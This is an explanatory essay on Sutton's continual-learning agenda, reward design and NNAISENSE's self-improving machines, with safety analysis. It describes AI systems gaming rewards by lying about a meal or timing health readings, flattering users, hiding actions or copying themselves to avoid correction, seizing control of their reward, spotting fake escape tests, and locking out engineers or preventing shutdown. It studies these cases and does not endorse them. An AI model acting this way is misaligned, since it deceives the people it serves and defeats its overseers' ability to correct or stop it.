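Language models improved quickly during 2025 and 2026, particularly at programming and mathematics, without the continual learning that Sutton considers essential. This is the best evidence against him. In June 2026, according to The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Rich Sutton founds Oak Lab to build AI agents*, he argued that generative AI is good at imitation but can't make real discoveries because it can't evaluate its own output. In mathematics, at least, a model doesn't need to judge its own work, because a program such as Lean can check each step of a proof. Sutton more or less granted this when he told Sequoia Capital that machines can do mathematics because the rules are known in advance, as they are in Go, and that the hard cases are those where the agent has to learn the rules.

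That defence applies to many activities, since nobody has written down the rules of running a hospital or raising a child. But it also makes his position harder to test, because he can say that each new success of language models didn't require real learning. In his notes, Carmack proposed a fairer test, which was whether a language model could carefully learn to do well in an environment unlike anything in its training. He said that if it could, even very inefficiently, that would be an important bitter lesson. Since then, language models have become much better at working out unfamiliar games and tasks as they go, without changes to their weights.

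Sutton calls language models both an example of the bitter lesson and a counterexample. They succeeded by using enormous amounts of computing power, but they depend on human writing, which will run out. He may be right that they will reach a limit, but they could improve a lot before then, and companies could add continual learning later. Javed thinks this is possible if companies train a new model with the right algorithms. Oak Lab's ideas might then matter most as improvements to the kind of system Sutton hopes to replace.

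## Whether an agent that never stops learning can be kept safe

The makers of a language model can stop training it, test it and release exactly the model they tested. Sutton wants to give this up for an agent that keeps changing for as long as it runs. Language models would also keep changing if their makers adopted continual learning, as Javed thinks they could. The safety of such an agent has little to do with Sutton's opinion of succession and depends instead on who chooses the reward, how much we can still learn from a test after the weights have changed, and whether people can correct the agent later.

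### The reward hypothesis

In the Alberta Plan, the reward is one of the signals the agent receives, and someone has to decide what it will be. Sutton's reward hypothesis is that whatever we mean by goals and purposes can be "well thought of" as maximizing the expected total of a single number that the agent receives.

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out exactly what has to be true for this to hold. (Bowling also helped write the Alberta Plan.) They start with a person's preferences between histories, a history being everything the agent observes and does over some period, and between gambles that lead to different histories. They proved that a suitable reward exists if and only if the preferences meet five conditions:

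1. Given any two options, the person prefers one or is indifferent between them.
2. If the person likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, they like A at least as much as C.
3. A preference for A over B survives if we mix both with the same chance of C.
4. If A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
5. Putting the same event before two histories multiplies the difference in value between them by a factor from 0 to 1, which depends only on that event.

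If $t$ is an event and $h$ is the history that follows it, the value $u$ of the whole is then

$$u(t \cdot h) = r(t) + \gamma(t)\,u(h),$$

where $r(t)$ is the reward for the event and $\gamma(t)$ is the factor in the fifth condition. This is the usual sum of discounted rewards, except that the discount can vary from one event to another.

The conditions exclude some natural safety rules, although they look harmless. Suppose you tell a kitchen robot to save you as much time as it can without breaking more than one plate a day on average. If it works fast, it saves 20 minutes a day but breaks two plates. If it works carefully, it saves 10 minutes and breaks none, so you prefer careful work. Now suppose a coin toss each morning decides whether the robot works at all. Fast work then saves 10 minutes and breaks one plate on average, which your rule allows, while careful work saves only 5 minutes,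 so you prefer fast work. The coin toss affects both options equally, so this reversal violates the third condition. Bowling and colleagues give a more abstract example of the same problem.

You could get round this by penalizing the robot 6 minutes for every plate it breaks. Fast work would then be worth 8 minutes and careful work 10. But you would have to know the right penalty, and the robot would still break a plate whenever doing so saved more than 6 minutes. The fourth condition also rules out treating a harm as infinitely bad. It implies that some tiny risk of killing a child is worth taking for a cup of tea. People who drive to a café seem to accept this, but few would want to program a robot to accept it.

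The fifth condition causes trouble when the value of an action depends on what has already happened. Suppose a robot should water an orchid once a day. A reward that depends only on the present moment can't express this unless the robot can see or remember whether it has already watered the plant today. Abel, Dabney and colleagues proved in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) that no such reward exists for some tasks. Giving the agent a better summary of its past often solves the problem, so this is probably the least worrying of the exceptions.

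Even when a suitable reward exists, it doesn't help much unless somebody can find it. Bowling and colleagues describe an efficient way to construct the reward from a person's preferences, but the method needs those preferences first. They also point out that the goal is often a designer's, not the agent's. The preferences then concern what the designer observes, so the reward can leave out any harm the designer never sees.

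### An assistant that cooks for approval

Suppose Frank, who has high blood pressure and loves salt, buys a household assistant that cooks. Its reward is the score out of 10 he gives each dinner. He wants to enjoy his food, but he also wants to live to 90.

| What the assistant does | Frank's average score | Total with 4 points for a good blood pressure reading |
|---|---|---|
| Serves low-salt soup | 5 | 9 |
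| Serves salty stew | 8 | 8 |
| Serves salty stew and calls it low-salt | 8.1 | 8.1 |
| Serves salty stew and measures his blood pressure only when it is lowest | 8 | 12 |

In the third row, Frank is assumed to give the stew 9 when he believes it is healthy and 0 when he discovers the truth, which happens one night in ten. His average score is $0.9 \times 9 + 0.1 \times 0 = 8.1$, so an assistant rewarded only by his scores will learn to serve the stew and lie about it. It can learn this without any wish to deceive him, just by trying the lie once or twice and getting a higher score.

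When Frank finds out, he is furious, and the assistant learns from that too. But it could learn to stop lying or to hide the salt where he won't look. Either would prevent another score of 0, and hiding the salt would let it keep getting 9s.

In April 2025 OpenAI updated the main model behind ChatGPT, partly by training it on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of its answers. The new version flattered people and praised their bad ideas, and OpenAI withdrew it within days. The company later said that the ratings had probably weakened another training signal that had kept flattery in check.

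*Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), a chapter by David Silver, who led DeepMind's work on AlphaGo, and his former teacher Sutton, proposes a way to choose better rewards. Silver and Sutton criticise how companies usually train language models, in which a person rates an answer without seeing what comes of it, much like judging a cake by its recipe. An agent trained this way won't discover anything the rater can't appreciate, so they prefer "grounded" rewards, which measure what happens in the world. Frank's score is grounded, because he gives it after eating. But the worst effects of the salt may not show up until twenty years after he scores the dinner.

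Silver and Sutton would therefore use a neural network to combine several signals into a reward, based on what the user wants and what is happening. If the user asked to get fitter, for example, the network might use heart rate, sleep and steps walked. The user's satisfaction would be used to adjust the network, so that the reward came to match what the user wanted as the agent learned to earn it. They hope that a small amount of human feedback could guide a large amount of learning in this way.

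This would help Frank. With 4 points for a good blood pressure reading, honest soup scores higher than honest stew. Unfortunately, the assistant can score even higher by choosing when to take the reading, as the last row of the table shows.

Steven Byrnes (2025), in *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, thinks every such combination will fail if the agent is capable enough. Byrnes works full-time on making reinforcement learning agents safe, and unlike most critics of Sutton, he agrees that powerful AI will probably be of this kind. An agent rewarded for the user's step count could strap the tracker to a paint shaker, one rewarded for Spanish exam results could bribe the examiner, and one rewarded for signs of happiness could force people to produce them. He compares the set of possible rewards to a "100-dimensional snake pit", since a clever way of choosing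 between rewards doesn't help if all of them are dangerous.

His argument is more convincing for superhuman agents than for a kitchen assistant. Frank's doctor could take his blood pressure, and every independent check makes cheating harder, until honest cooking becomes the easiest way for a fairly simple assistant to earn its reward. A more far-sighted one might even cut the salt slightly each week until Frank gave the soup an 8, which would earn 12 points, as much as the trick with the readings. So a grounded reward can lead to good behaviour, but its designer has to make sure that cheating doesn't earn more reward, and this gets harder as the agent gets better at finding ways to cheat.

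A good reward might not be enough either, because the agent plans using its value function, a learned estimate of future reward that may be wrong about situations it hasn't met. Byrnes uses people as an example. Many avoid an addictive drug because they don't want to become addicted, even though taking it would be very rewarding. Some alcoholics take disulfiram, which makes drinking unpleasant, and so in effect change their own reward. We admire them for it, but an agent that did the same could stop the reward its designers had chosen from changing what it currently valued.

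### Testing an agent that will change

Sutton said in his interview with Sequoia Capital that the knowledge in a language model stays correct because people made sure it was correct and then froze it. He wants to build a mind that keeps itself organised instead, without "drifting off into crazy land", and he called this probably Oak Lab's biggest ambition. So, by his own account, an agent that keeps learning needs something to replace the freeze, and he hasn't built it yet.

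Suppose engineers test a frozen system 3,000 times and it never does anything dangerous. A standard rule of statistics divides 3 by the number of trials, so they can be about 95 per cent confident that the true rate of dangerous behaviour is below

$$\frac{3}{3{,}000} = 0.1 \text{ per cent}.$$

The figure holds only for situations like those tested, which is already a serious limitation. If the system keeps learning after the test, the figure also applies to weights the system no longer has.

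Early in 2025, Betley and colleagues reported that they had further trained a language model on about 6,000 examples of code with hidden security flaws. The examples contained nothing about ethics or politics. Afterwards, when asked unrelated questions, the model sometimes said that AIs should enslave humans. It gave answers of this sort about a fifth of the time on a selected set of questions. Nobody would deliberately train a household assistant on such data, but the result shows that tests of a model's everyday conversation may no longer hold after even a small amount of training on something that seems unrelated.

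The algorithms in the Alberta Plan might make a continually learning agent easier or harder to keep safe. If each weight has its own step size, years of good behaviour could make the weights behind it hard to change, but an early bad habit could become entrenched in the same way. Continual backpropagation might also reset the units behind a safe habit that the agent rarely needed.

There would also be many more agents to test. Javed told Sequoia Capital that he wants to teach his own version of a model without having to "fight with 100,000 other people" over what it learns. If 100,000 people each taught their own copy, there would soon be 100,000 different agents, and a company could hardly retest each of them every night.

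The big world hypothesis seems to make the problem worse, although this is an inference that Sutton and Javed didn't discuss in the interview. A testing laboratory, like any simulation, is a small, simplified world. If an agent can't learn in a simulation how to behave outside it, we should expect laboratory tests to be a poor guide to how the agent will behave after release. Sutton's argument for learning after release is therefore also a reason to expect less from testing beforehand.

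The inference has limits, because a test can be useful without reproducing the whole world. Crash tests don't reproduce every road, but they have made cars much safer because the laws of physics are the same in the laboratory. Some dangerous tendencies may also be general enough to show up in a small simulated world. If an agent cheats at every game its testers give it, they can see that something is wrong even if the simulation is imperfect.

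Engineers could also test the learning process. They might put 100 copies of the assistant into 100 homes for a year and see what each one becomes. This would tell them more than examining a single copy on its first day, but they would still have to guess how long to wait. If the *Nature* researchers had stopped watching their simulated ant at its peak, it would have looked excellent. (The ant lost an ability and didn't become malicious, but a change in its goals could take just as long to appear.)

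Another option is to keep some safeguards out of the learning, like the reflex that protects the motors of Keen's Atari robot from too much current. The agent's learning can't change the reflex, so a test of the reflex remains valid. But specifying which conversations are dangerous is much harder than specifying which currents are.

Testing gets harder still if the agent understands what is going on. Cohen, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Regulating advanced artificial agents*, argue that tests are unlikely to uncover dangerous tendencies in a sufficiently capable agent that plans far ahead. Cohen's institute, CHAI, describes the dilemma in its summary, *Regulating Advanced Artificial Agents* (2024). To find out whether an AI would escape human control, testers have to give it what looks like a chance to escape. A real chance makes the test dangerous, but a clever agent may notice a fake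 one and behave well. Frozen systems pose the same dilemma, though an agent that learns from every test could get better at recognising them.

Testers may also find it harder to see what the agent is thinking. Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, in words that people can read, though it isn't always a reliable guide. Silver and Sutton doubt that human language is the best medium for thought and expect agents to find more efficient ones. They accept that this may make future systems harder to interpret.

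### Three claims about safety

Silver and Sutton write that people will by default have fewer chances to intervene when agents act on their own for long periods, and that more research is "surely required". But they also claim that learning from experience could make AI safer in three ways.

Silver and Sutton's first claim is that an agent can notice when something has changed. A care robot that no longer learns might keep bringing visitors into an old man's bedroom after a pandemic has begun, whereas one that still learns could stop doing so. Silver and Sutton add that an agent could recognise when its behaviour worried or upset people, and change it.

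This is an advantage over a machine that can't adapt. But Byrnes objects that an agent can notice distress without caring about it. Watching a man queue for ice cream teaches you how to get some, but gives you no reason to queue unless you already want it. An agent might likewise learn what upsets people and use the knowledge only to get its way, as a con artist does.

Byrnes thinks today's language models are a misleading guide here. They pick up a good deal of ordinary human decency by learning to produce the kind of text people write. An agent that learned almost entirely from reward wouldn't pick this up. If he is right, the human data that Sutton regards as a crutch is also one of the main reasons existing models are fairly pleasant to deal with.

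Silver and Sutton's second claim is that a mistaken reward could be corrected in time. They use the well-known example of an AI that turns the whole Earth into paperclips because someone told it to make as many as possible. They argue that if the reward responded to signs of human concern, it could change long before the AI used up the Earth. They compare this to the way people set goals for one another and revise them when somebody games the system. They also admit that, as with people, there is "no guarantee of perfect alignment".

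Byrnes agrees that engineers can currently correct an agent through what he calls the usual debugging loop: train the agent, see what it does, switch it off, change something and try again. For example, an AI in a boat-racing game learned to collect points by going round in circles while on fire, and engineers could respond by changing the scoring or the course. Byrnes expects the loop to keep working for quite a while and to produce impressive, profitable products.

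He thinks debugging will fail once an agent can plan around the people doing it. Someone who expects the cafeteria to be closed packs a lunch. Similarly, an agent that expects its designers to change its goals may hide what it is doing or copy itself to a computer they don't control. It could do this without resenting them, just as it would plan for any other obstacle.

Finally, Silver and Sutton claim that the time physical experience takes may act as a natural brake on self-improvement. This is plausible for medicine, but an agent doesn't need a clinical trial to get better at programming or at finding computer security holes. Slower self-improvement also only helps if people use the extra time to check what the agent is doing, which is hard if they can't interpret it.

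### Why a planner might resist correction

Cohen and colleagues make a more general argument than Byrnes, and it doesn't depend on the details of Silver and Sutton's proposal. If an advanced agent seeks reward and people might withhold it, the agent has a strong incentive to remove those people from the process, given the opportunity. Cohen and colleagues extend the argument to agents that make long-term plans in pursuit of other goals, since being stopped would interfere with those too.

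A simple model, which isn't theirs, shows why planning far ahead matters so much. An agent earns 1 point a day for as long as people let it. Each day there is a chance $s$ that they will cut off its reward for good. It could instead try to seize control of the reward, with a chance $q$ of succeeding and earning a point a day forever. If it fails, it gets nothing. With a daily discount $\gamma$, cooperating is worth $1/(1-\gamma(1-s))$ and the attempt is worth $q/(1-\gamma)$, so the attempt pays if

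$$q > \frac{1-\gamma}{1-\gamma(1-s)}.$$

If $s$ is 1 in 1,000, the results are as follows.

| Daily discount $\gamma$ | Roughly how far ahead the agent looks | Chance of success that makes the attempt worthwhile |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 days | 99% |
| 0.999 | 3 years | 50% |
| 0.99999 | 270 years | 1% |

An agent that cares mainly about the next ten days has almost nothing to gain from a risky attempt, while one that looks centuries ahead would take a 1 per cent chance of success. Agents in the later steps of the Alberta Plan don't discount future rewards at all. In this model, such an agent would find any chance of success worth taking, because otherwise its reward would certainly stop one day.

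Real agents would differ from this. An agent would try to seize control only if it understood that it could and its value function rated the attempt above cooperating. People could also make cooperation more attractive by promising never to cut off a well-behaved agent. With $s$ at zero, seizing control would match cooperating only if success were certain. But withholding reward is one of the main ways to correct a reinforcement learner, so people who gave it up would have less power to deal with an agent that only seemed well behaved.

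Designers might instead limit how far ahead the agent plans. Byrnes notes that other researchers at DeepMind have studied MONA, a method that discourages an agent from following long plans that people don't understand. He thinks MONA would probably remove much of such agents' usefulness. Silver and Sutton want agents that can pursue health or scientific discoveries for years, so they would presumably also find it too restrictive.

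Cohen and colleagues conclude that nobody should be allowed to build sufficiently capable agents of this kind. The argument supports great caution, but a ban requires someone to define "sufficiently capable", and an agent that struggles to play *Pong* with a new joystick is presumably well below that threshold.

### Replies from the reinforcement learning side

Silver said more about this in a DeepMind podcast, which Byrnes quotes, than in his chapter with Sutton. He imagined a system whose overall goal was to support human well-being and which understood people's signals of distress and happiness. It would change course as soon as making paperclips began to upset anyone. He added, "I don't want to claim that we have the answers", and said an enormous amount of research remained.

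That position is more modest than Byrnes's criticism might suggest, but it doesn't explain the hardest part, which is how to give the agent the right goal. If the agent's overall goal really were human well-being, it would have a reason to welcome correction. Byrnes asks what reward would give it that goal, and Silver's answer relies on signals that a clever agent could manipulate.

A commenter on Byrnes's post suggested that companies may have to solve reward cheating anyway, because an agent that fakes its results isn't much use, so the tools for preventing cheating might arrive along with the abilities that make such an agent dangerous. Byrnes expects companies to fix the cheating they can see, but he doubts that this will help with an agent that cheats only when it can get away with it.

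Another commenter pointed out that people also learn partly from reward, yet many refuse to cheat. A mathematician would probably turn down a drug that only made her feel she had proved a famous theorem, and a captured revolutionary may endure torture to keep a secret. Byrnes replied that the human reward system includes social drives, such as the wish to be liked and admired, which can outweigh pain. This is encouraging because it suggests that some reward can produce a decent agent. Byrnes thinks such a reward probably exists for AI and is trying to find it, but says nobody yet knows how to write it down.

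Byrnes also grants that continual learning has an advantage. A frozen system may make the same mistake every time it meets a strange situation, whereas an agent that keeps learning becomes familiar with the situation after going through it once. He makes exceptions for irreversible actions, such as burning down a house, and for situations the agent deliberately avoids. Still, he argues in *Foom & Doom 2* (2025) that open-ended learning brings severe alignment problems of its own.

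It counts for more with small, slow agents. A robot about as capable as a toddler, which is what Carmack hoped to build, couldn't outwit the adults around it. They could watch it make mistakes, adjust its reward and learn which adjustments worked. If it had to learn at the speed of the physical world, they might see a bad habit develop over weeks. They could also save its weights every evening and restore an earlier version if something went wrong, as OpenAI did with its flattering model. (The robot would lose whatever it had learned since, and someone would have to work out when the trouble began.)

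This is probably the best safety argument for Sutton's approach. It gives researchers a chance to make their mistakes with agents too weak to do much harm. But what they learn might not carry over to stronger agents. Correction works on a toddler partly because the toddler can't stop it, and a stronger agent might be able to. The agents also might not stay few or slow. If people copied them, as Sutton expects, they would also copy any unnoticed bad habits.

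### What the Alberta Plan leaves open

Sutton and his colleagues are frank about the plan's technical difficulties. According to the Czech Technical University's abstract for a talk Sutton gave in Prague, the plan eventually comes down to finding the right abstractions and planning efficiently with them. All twelve steps involve continual learning and learning how to learn. Sutton and his colleagues also account for the agent's limited computing power and the fact that it may share its world with other agents.

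None of the Alberta Plan's twelve steps covers choosing a reward acceptable to people, checking an agent after it has changed, or making sure that people can still correct it. That is understandable in a plan for basic research, since simple rewards are a reasonable place to start studying how learning works. But a company can add a filter to a language model once training is finished, while the Alberta agent never stops learning, and safety would be hard to add later if that learning can undo it.

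The abstract also says that the plan "expends no effort trying to capture domain knowledge". This follows from the bitter lesson and may well be the right way to make an agent capable. But knowledge of what hurts people, and how much they mind, is also domain knowledge. The agent would have to learn it from experience, and only its reward could give it a reason to act on that knowledge.

Sutton hopes for a mind that stays coherent, which is the closest his programme comes to a safety requirement. If he succeeds, the agent might avoid the slow drift that makes early tests worthless. But a coherent agent can still have bad goals. Frank's assistant could have a perfectly coherent understanding of salt, blood pressure and Frank, and use it to time the readings.

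## What NNAISENSE set out to build and what it sold

The Alberta Plan's agent changes itself all the time, without anyone having to show in advance that a change will help. Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, by contrast, must prove that a rewrite of its software will help before making it. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) described the machine eleven years before he and his colleagues founded NNAISENSE. Schmidhuber thanked Faustino Gomez, who later ran the company, among others for comments on the paper.

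NNAISENSE said its "ultimate goal" was to market general-purpose AIs, according to *NNAISENSE*, a datacareer.ch profile for job seekers. The company presented its work in steel, finance, mobile devices and self-driving vehicles as a way to test its technology. It had 25 employees when Vance visited Lugano for *Deeper Minds* (2018), his *Bloomberg Businessweek* article. Schmidhuber told him, "My team plans to change the course of human history."

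NNAISENSE doesn't seem to have built a Gödel machine, and neither has anyone else. But the design shows most clearly what Schmidhuber means by a self-improving machine, and how safe even a perfect one would be.

### How a Gödel machine works

Suppose a glass factory wants a Gödel machine to run its furnace.

1. Engineers load an ordinary control program, which can be mediocre, and a second program that searches for proofs.
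2. They add axioms, the statements that a proof may take for granted. These describe the hardware, the software itself, whatever the engineers know about the furnace, and the goal.
3. The searcher generates possible replacements for the machine's software and looks for a proof that switching to one of them would be better than carrying on.
4. If it finds a proof in time, the machine switches. The replacement may change everything, including the searcher.

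The goal takes the form of a utility function $u$, which gives a number to each situation the machine could be in. Typically this is the total reward it can expect over the rest of its life, from the present time $t$ to the end $T$:

$$u = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{\tau=t}^{T} r(\tau)\right].$$

The searcher has to prove that

$$u(\text{switch now}) > u(\text{keep searching}).$$

The right-hand side of the inequality accounts for better replacements that the machine might find later. Suppose the present software will earn 1,000 points and a replacement would earn 1,030. If the machine can expect to find a replacement worth 1,100 next week, and switching now would rule that out, then continuing to search is worth nearly 1,100. That is more than 1,030, so the inequality is false and the machine keeps searching. Schmidhuber calls a switch that satisfies the inequality globally optimal, though only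 relative to the alternatives that the machine's own search could produce.

The same reasoning applies to later rewrites. A replacement that would earn a little more today but ruin the software next year has a low expected total, so the machine can't prove it is an improvement.

The logician Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that any consistent set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements without a proof. A Gödel machine therefore has to ignore any improvement it can't prove, however good. Schmidhuber isn't troubled by this, because he thinks people are in the same position. His theorem also assumes that the axioms are consistent, but another of Gödel's results implies that the machine couldn't prove this from those axioms alone.

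A more practical obstacle is the time needed to find proofs. Schmidhuber's searcher runs programs that write proofs, and gives less time to longer ones. If each instruction comes from a list of ten, a program of 30 instructions gets about one part in $10^{30}$ of the time. Even if that program needed only 1,000 steps to find a proof, the whole search would take roughly $10^{33}$ steps. A computer that performed $10^{18}$ steps a second would need about 30 million years. The machine could speed up its searcher, but only after finding a first proof. People could also supply useful theorems at the start, though Schmidhuber leaves open which ones.

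### What the proof leaves out

If the axioms are true, the proof guarantees that a rewrite serves the goal the engineers wrote, but not that they wrote the right goal. In *2006* (2007), a survey of AI's past and future, Schmidhuber describes the goal as an "arbitrary user-defined utility function", and the method works equally well however good or terrible that function is.

Suppose the factory's engineers count the value of the glass and the cost of the gas, but forget the people who clean the furnace. The machine proves that a shorter cooling period before each cleaning would raise profits by 0.1 per cent, so it makes the change and somebody gets burned. The proof is correct, so checking it again wouldn't have prevented the injury.

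The engineers might then try to add a penalty for injuries. According to Schmidhuber, a Gödel machine can change its own utility function, but only if the new one is better by the standards of the old one. He offers this as a reassurance, since it stops the machine from adopting a bogus goal that promises easy rewards. But it protects a bad goal equally well. A goal that penalizes injuries is worse when judged by profit alone, so the machine would not adopt it. If the machine could prove that locking the engineers out would raise profits, it would lock them out.

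The rule also doesn't stop the machine from seizing control of its reward, which Cohen and colleagues fear, because the machine could do that without changing its utility function. Schmidhuber mentions tasks in which "reward is maximized by becoming dumb", because the machine does best by repeating one pleasurable action forever and deleting most of its software. He calls such environments uninteresting, but they would be a problem for the machine's owner.

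Some of his other examples are more worrying than he seems to have intended. A machine with a 100-year life might spend the first ten years building faster hardware from the physical resources around it. His formula for total reward also allows for actions that extend the machine's life, and a machine that people plan to switch off could extend its life by stopping them.

A Gödel machine's need for proof would probably stop it from doing any of this. To prove that locking out the engineers would benefit it, the machine would need axioms about how people react to being locked out, and nobody knows how to write those. Schmidhuber lets the machine reason about probabilities, but it would still have to prove things about them. A machine that could prove very little would keep running its original program, which would make it fairly safe but useless to a company that wanted to sell it.

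### Runners, commands and evolution

The research NNAISENSE published and the contests it entered had little to do with proofs. In 2017 it won "Learning to Run", according to the title of a video that startup.ch lists. Kidziński, Mohanty and colleagues organised the contest, which attracted 442 teams, and describe it in *Learning to Run challenge* (2018). Each team had to control a simulated skeleton with 18 leg muscles. A hundred times a second, for ten seconds, the controller received 41 measurements and set how strongly to excite each muscle. The organisers placed soft balls on the course as obstacles and weakened some of the muscles. The teams didn't know where the balls would be in the final test.

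All the leading teams used reinforcement learning, including NNAISENSE, whose members titled their chapter on the contest "Reinforcement Learning to Run... Fast". The best score was 45.97, or nearly 46 metres in ten seconds, while the organisers' example program scored about 20.

The contest also contained a small example of a badly written goal. If $X$ is the distance covered and $L$ measures the force on the ligaments, the score was

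$$X(T) - 10^{-7}\int_0^T \sqrt{L(t)}\,dt.$$

The second part was a penalty for running in a way that would injure a person. The organisers had made it much smaller than they intended, so the winning controllers were penalised less for straining the runner's joints. They also made the runner land with its knees bent too far, though this may have had other causes.

NNAISENSE's most original research was probably upside-down reinforcement learning. Ordinary reinforcement learners, such as Sutton's designs, predict how much reward an action will bring. In *Reinforcement Learning Upside Down*, a joint report of NNAISENSE and IDSIA, Schmidhuber (2019) proposed giving the agent the desired reward as a command, such as "get 100 points in ten steps". If the agent earns 15 points in the first step, the command becomes "get 85 points in nine steps".

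The agent learns from hindsight. Suppose it once turned left and earned 2 points, then lost 1 point on the next move. Turning right at the start earned 1 point straight away. From these two attempts it can learn three lessons:

| Command | First action |
|---|---|
| Get 2 points in one step | Turn left |
| Get 1 point in one step | Turn right |
| Get 1 point in two steps | Turn left |

The agent can learn even from a disappointing attempt, because the attempt is still an accurate example of how to get that result. A neural network generalises from many such examples to commands it has never carried out.

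In *Training Agents using Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Srivastava, Shyam and colleagues tested the method on four tasks, with 20 runs of each. Four of the five researchers, including Schmidhuber, listed NNAISENSE as an affiliation. Their agent landed a simulated spacecraft, though less efficiently than the best standard method. It beat both standard methods tested at dodging attacks in a scene based on *Doom*, and two of three at making a simulated swimmer move. It was much slower than the standard methods at learning to balance a double pendulum, and some runs never succeeded. When the researchers withheld all reward until the end of each attempt, the standard methods mostly became unstable or failed, while theirs kept much of its performance.

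The agent could also aim for less than the maximum score. In the spacecraft task, the correlation between requested and achieved scores was about 0.98. This might help with safety, because an agent asked to earn 100 points has less reason to do something extreme than one asked to earn as many as possible. However, some agents didn't produce very low scores when asked to, and nobody tested whether such an agent would be safer in a realistic setting.

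The agent can also learn to rely on luck. If a gamble yields 20 points one time in ten and nothing otherwise, all the agent's examples of getting 20 points involve gambling. When told to get 20, it will gamble and score 2 on average, even if it could reliably have scored 10. Srivastava and colleagues acknowledge that they have no general guarantee for highly random environments.

In August 2022 NNAISENSE released EvoTorch, which Craft's *NNAISENSE* describes as a library for evolutionary search, learning and planning. An evolutionary algorithm creates many versions of a solution, scores them and builds the next generation mainly from the best. It needs only the scores, so an engineer could use it to choose a machine's settings without a formula for how each one affects the result. A headline listed on startup.ch called EvoTorch the world's most advanced library of its kind, but that sounds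 like the company's own description.

### Glass tanks, turbine blades and parking

NNAISENSE's customers wanted help with much narrower problems. Controls, Drives & Automation's *NNAISENSE demonstrates power of AI via new website* (2020) describes three projects:

- SCHOTT, a maker of specialty glass, melts it in tanks at more than 1,600°C. NNAISENSE's networks analysed data from sensors in the tanks to help the operators keep conditions right.
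- Sulzer & Schmid uses drones to photograph the blades of wind turbines. NNAISENSE's software picked out possible damage for experts to examine.
- EOS makes machines that build metal parts by fusing powder with a laser. NNAISENSE modelled the process to increase output and reduce waste.

TRUMPF, a German maker of machine tools and lasers, was both a customer and an investor. It was probably the technology group whose investment was reported in December 2018. Dieter Kraft, who ran its investment arm, said in Metrology News' *TRUMPF Partners with NNAISENSE Cutting* that TRUMPF wanted to automate the last stage of cutting sheet metal, when a worker sorts finished parts into boxes. This is hard to automate because the parts vary so much in shape and thickness. Kraft had found only two companies with the potential to solve the problem, and chose NNAISENSE for its industrial experience. He also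 hoped for a good return on the investment.

The company worked with Audi on automatic parking and with Festo, a German automation firm, on a soft robot hand powered by compressed air. NNAISENSE later claimed to have created the hand, but the title of its video for a 2019 trade fair, "Learning to Manipulate the BionicSoftHand", suggests that its role was to teach the hand to handle objects. It also listed steel production among the industries it served, but did not name a steel maker.

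In this kind of work, safety means that a process runs reliably. Suppose a drone takes 1,000 photographs of a turbine and 20 show damage. If the software flags 19 of those and 49 of the others, experts check only 68 photographs but miss one that shows damage. The turbine's owner needs to know how often this happens and how bad the missed damage might be. A broken blade could kill somebody, but engineers know how to investigate these questions. The software can't search for ways to earn more reward by misleading the experts, as the assistant misled Frank.

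Srivastava and colleagues at the company named industrial process control as a possible use for their method. They warned that learning agents could behave unexpectedly and called for safeguards and rigorous tests in safe environments, but didn't propose any themselves.

### An AGI for sale

In November 2022 NNAISENSE (2022) announced the Adaptive Rational Core, or ARC, which it called the world's first AGI product for manufacturing, logistics and smart cities. The company said it was taking orders and already working with selected clients. The product appeared to bring its business in line with its aim. Bas Steunebrink, a co-founder and the company's Director of Artificial General Intelligence, had earlier written "Bounded Recursive Self-Improvement" with Schmidhuber and others.

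According to the announcement, ARC started with little or no knowledge, learned continually from experience, and kept a model of the factory that people could inspect. Much of this resembles what Sutton wants, but a system that runs a factory or a delivery network is not an AGI in the usual sense. NNAISENSE published no test results with the announcement, and it didn't claim that ARC rewrote its own code or proved anything about its changes.

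One of ARC's selling points was that a customer could give it a new task at any time "without the downtime of offline re-training, verification, and redeployment". This would attract factory owners, because downtime is expensive. But engineers verify a new control program offline to find its mistakes before they use it on something dangerous, such as molten glass. A model that people can inspect would help them, and NNAISENSE may have had another way to check ARC while it was running, but the announcement didn't mention one.

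ARC seems to have made little impression. Seven months later, Eponymous Pickle's blog post *Nnaisense* (2023) copied text from the company's home page, in which NNAISENSE again offered to inspect, model and control industrial processes, under the slogan "There is no off-the-shelf AI". That would be an odd slogan for a company whose main product was a general AI. ACATIS wanted the investment model when it bought NNAISENSE in 2025.

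### From proofs to tests at KAUST

Schmidhuber continued his work on self-improvement at King Abdullah University of Science and Technology (KAUST), with a much weaker requirement than proof. This work followed the approach of *Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025), by Jenny Zhang, Shengran Hu and colleagues, who weren't part of his group. They started with a coding agent, a program that uses a language model to write software, and got it to modify its own code. Each new version attempted a set of programming problems and joined an archive from which the system chose parents for later versions, favoring agents that had solved more problems.

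Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026), in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, argue that this is a poor way to choose parents. All eight researchers, including Schmidhuber, were at KAUST. They point out that a good programmer may produce bad descendants, and propose judging an agent by its whole family:

$$\text{family score} = \frac{\text{tests passed by the agent and all its descendants}}{\text{tests taken by the agent and all its descendants}}.$$

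In this invented example, Zhang's method would tend to prefer agent A, while the Huxley-Gödel Machine would usually choose agent B.

| Agent | Its own result | Its two children | Family score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 out of 10 | 4 and 3 out of 10 | 13/30, or 43% |
| B | 5 out of 10 | 7 and 8 out of 10 | 20/30, or 67% |

The machine selects partly at random, so families with few results can still be picked. After each test, it either creates another agent or tests an existing one further.

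Wang and colleagues proved that the machine could make the same decisions as a Gödel machine if it had the exact expected quality of each agent's best descendant. The theorem assumes that finding proofs uses no resources, that every rewrite uses the same amount, and that only the final agent matters. The real machine was built for the same purpose as a Gödel machine, but it has none of the guarantees because it only estimates that quality from test results.

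They compared it with Zhang's method and with an earlier one, the Self-Improving Coding Agent (SICA). Each method could run 800 tests.

| | 60 problems from SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot problems | Computing time for Polyglot |
|---|---|---|---|
| First agent | 40.0% | 20.3% | |
| SICA | 50.0% | 25.4% | 572 hours |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 53.3% | 27.1% | 2,385 hours |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | 56.7% | 30.5% | 347 hours |

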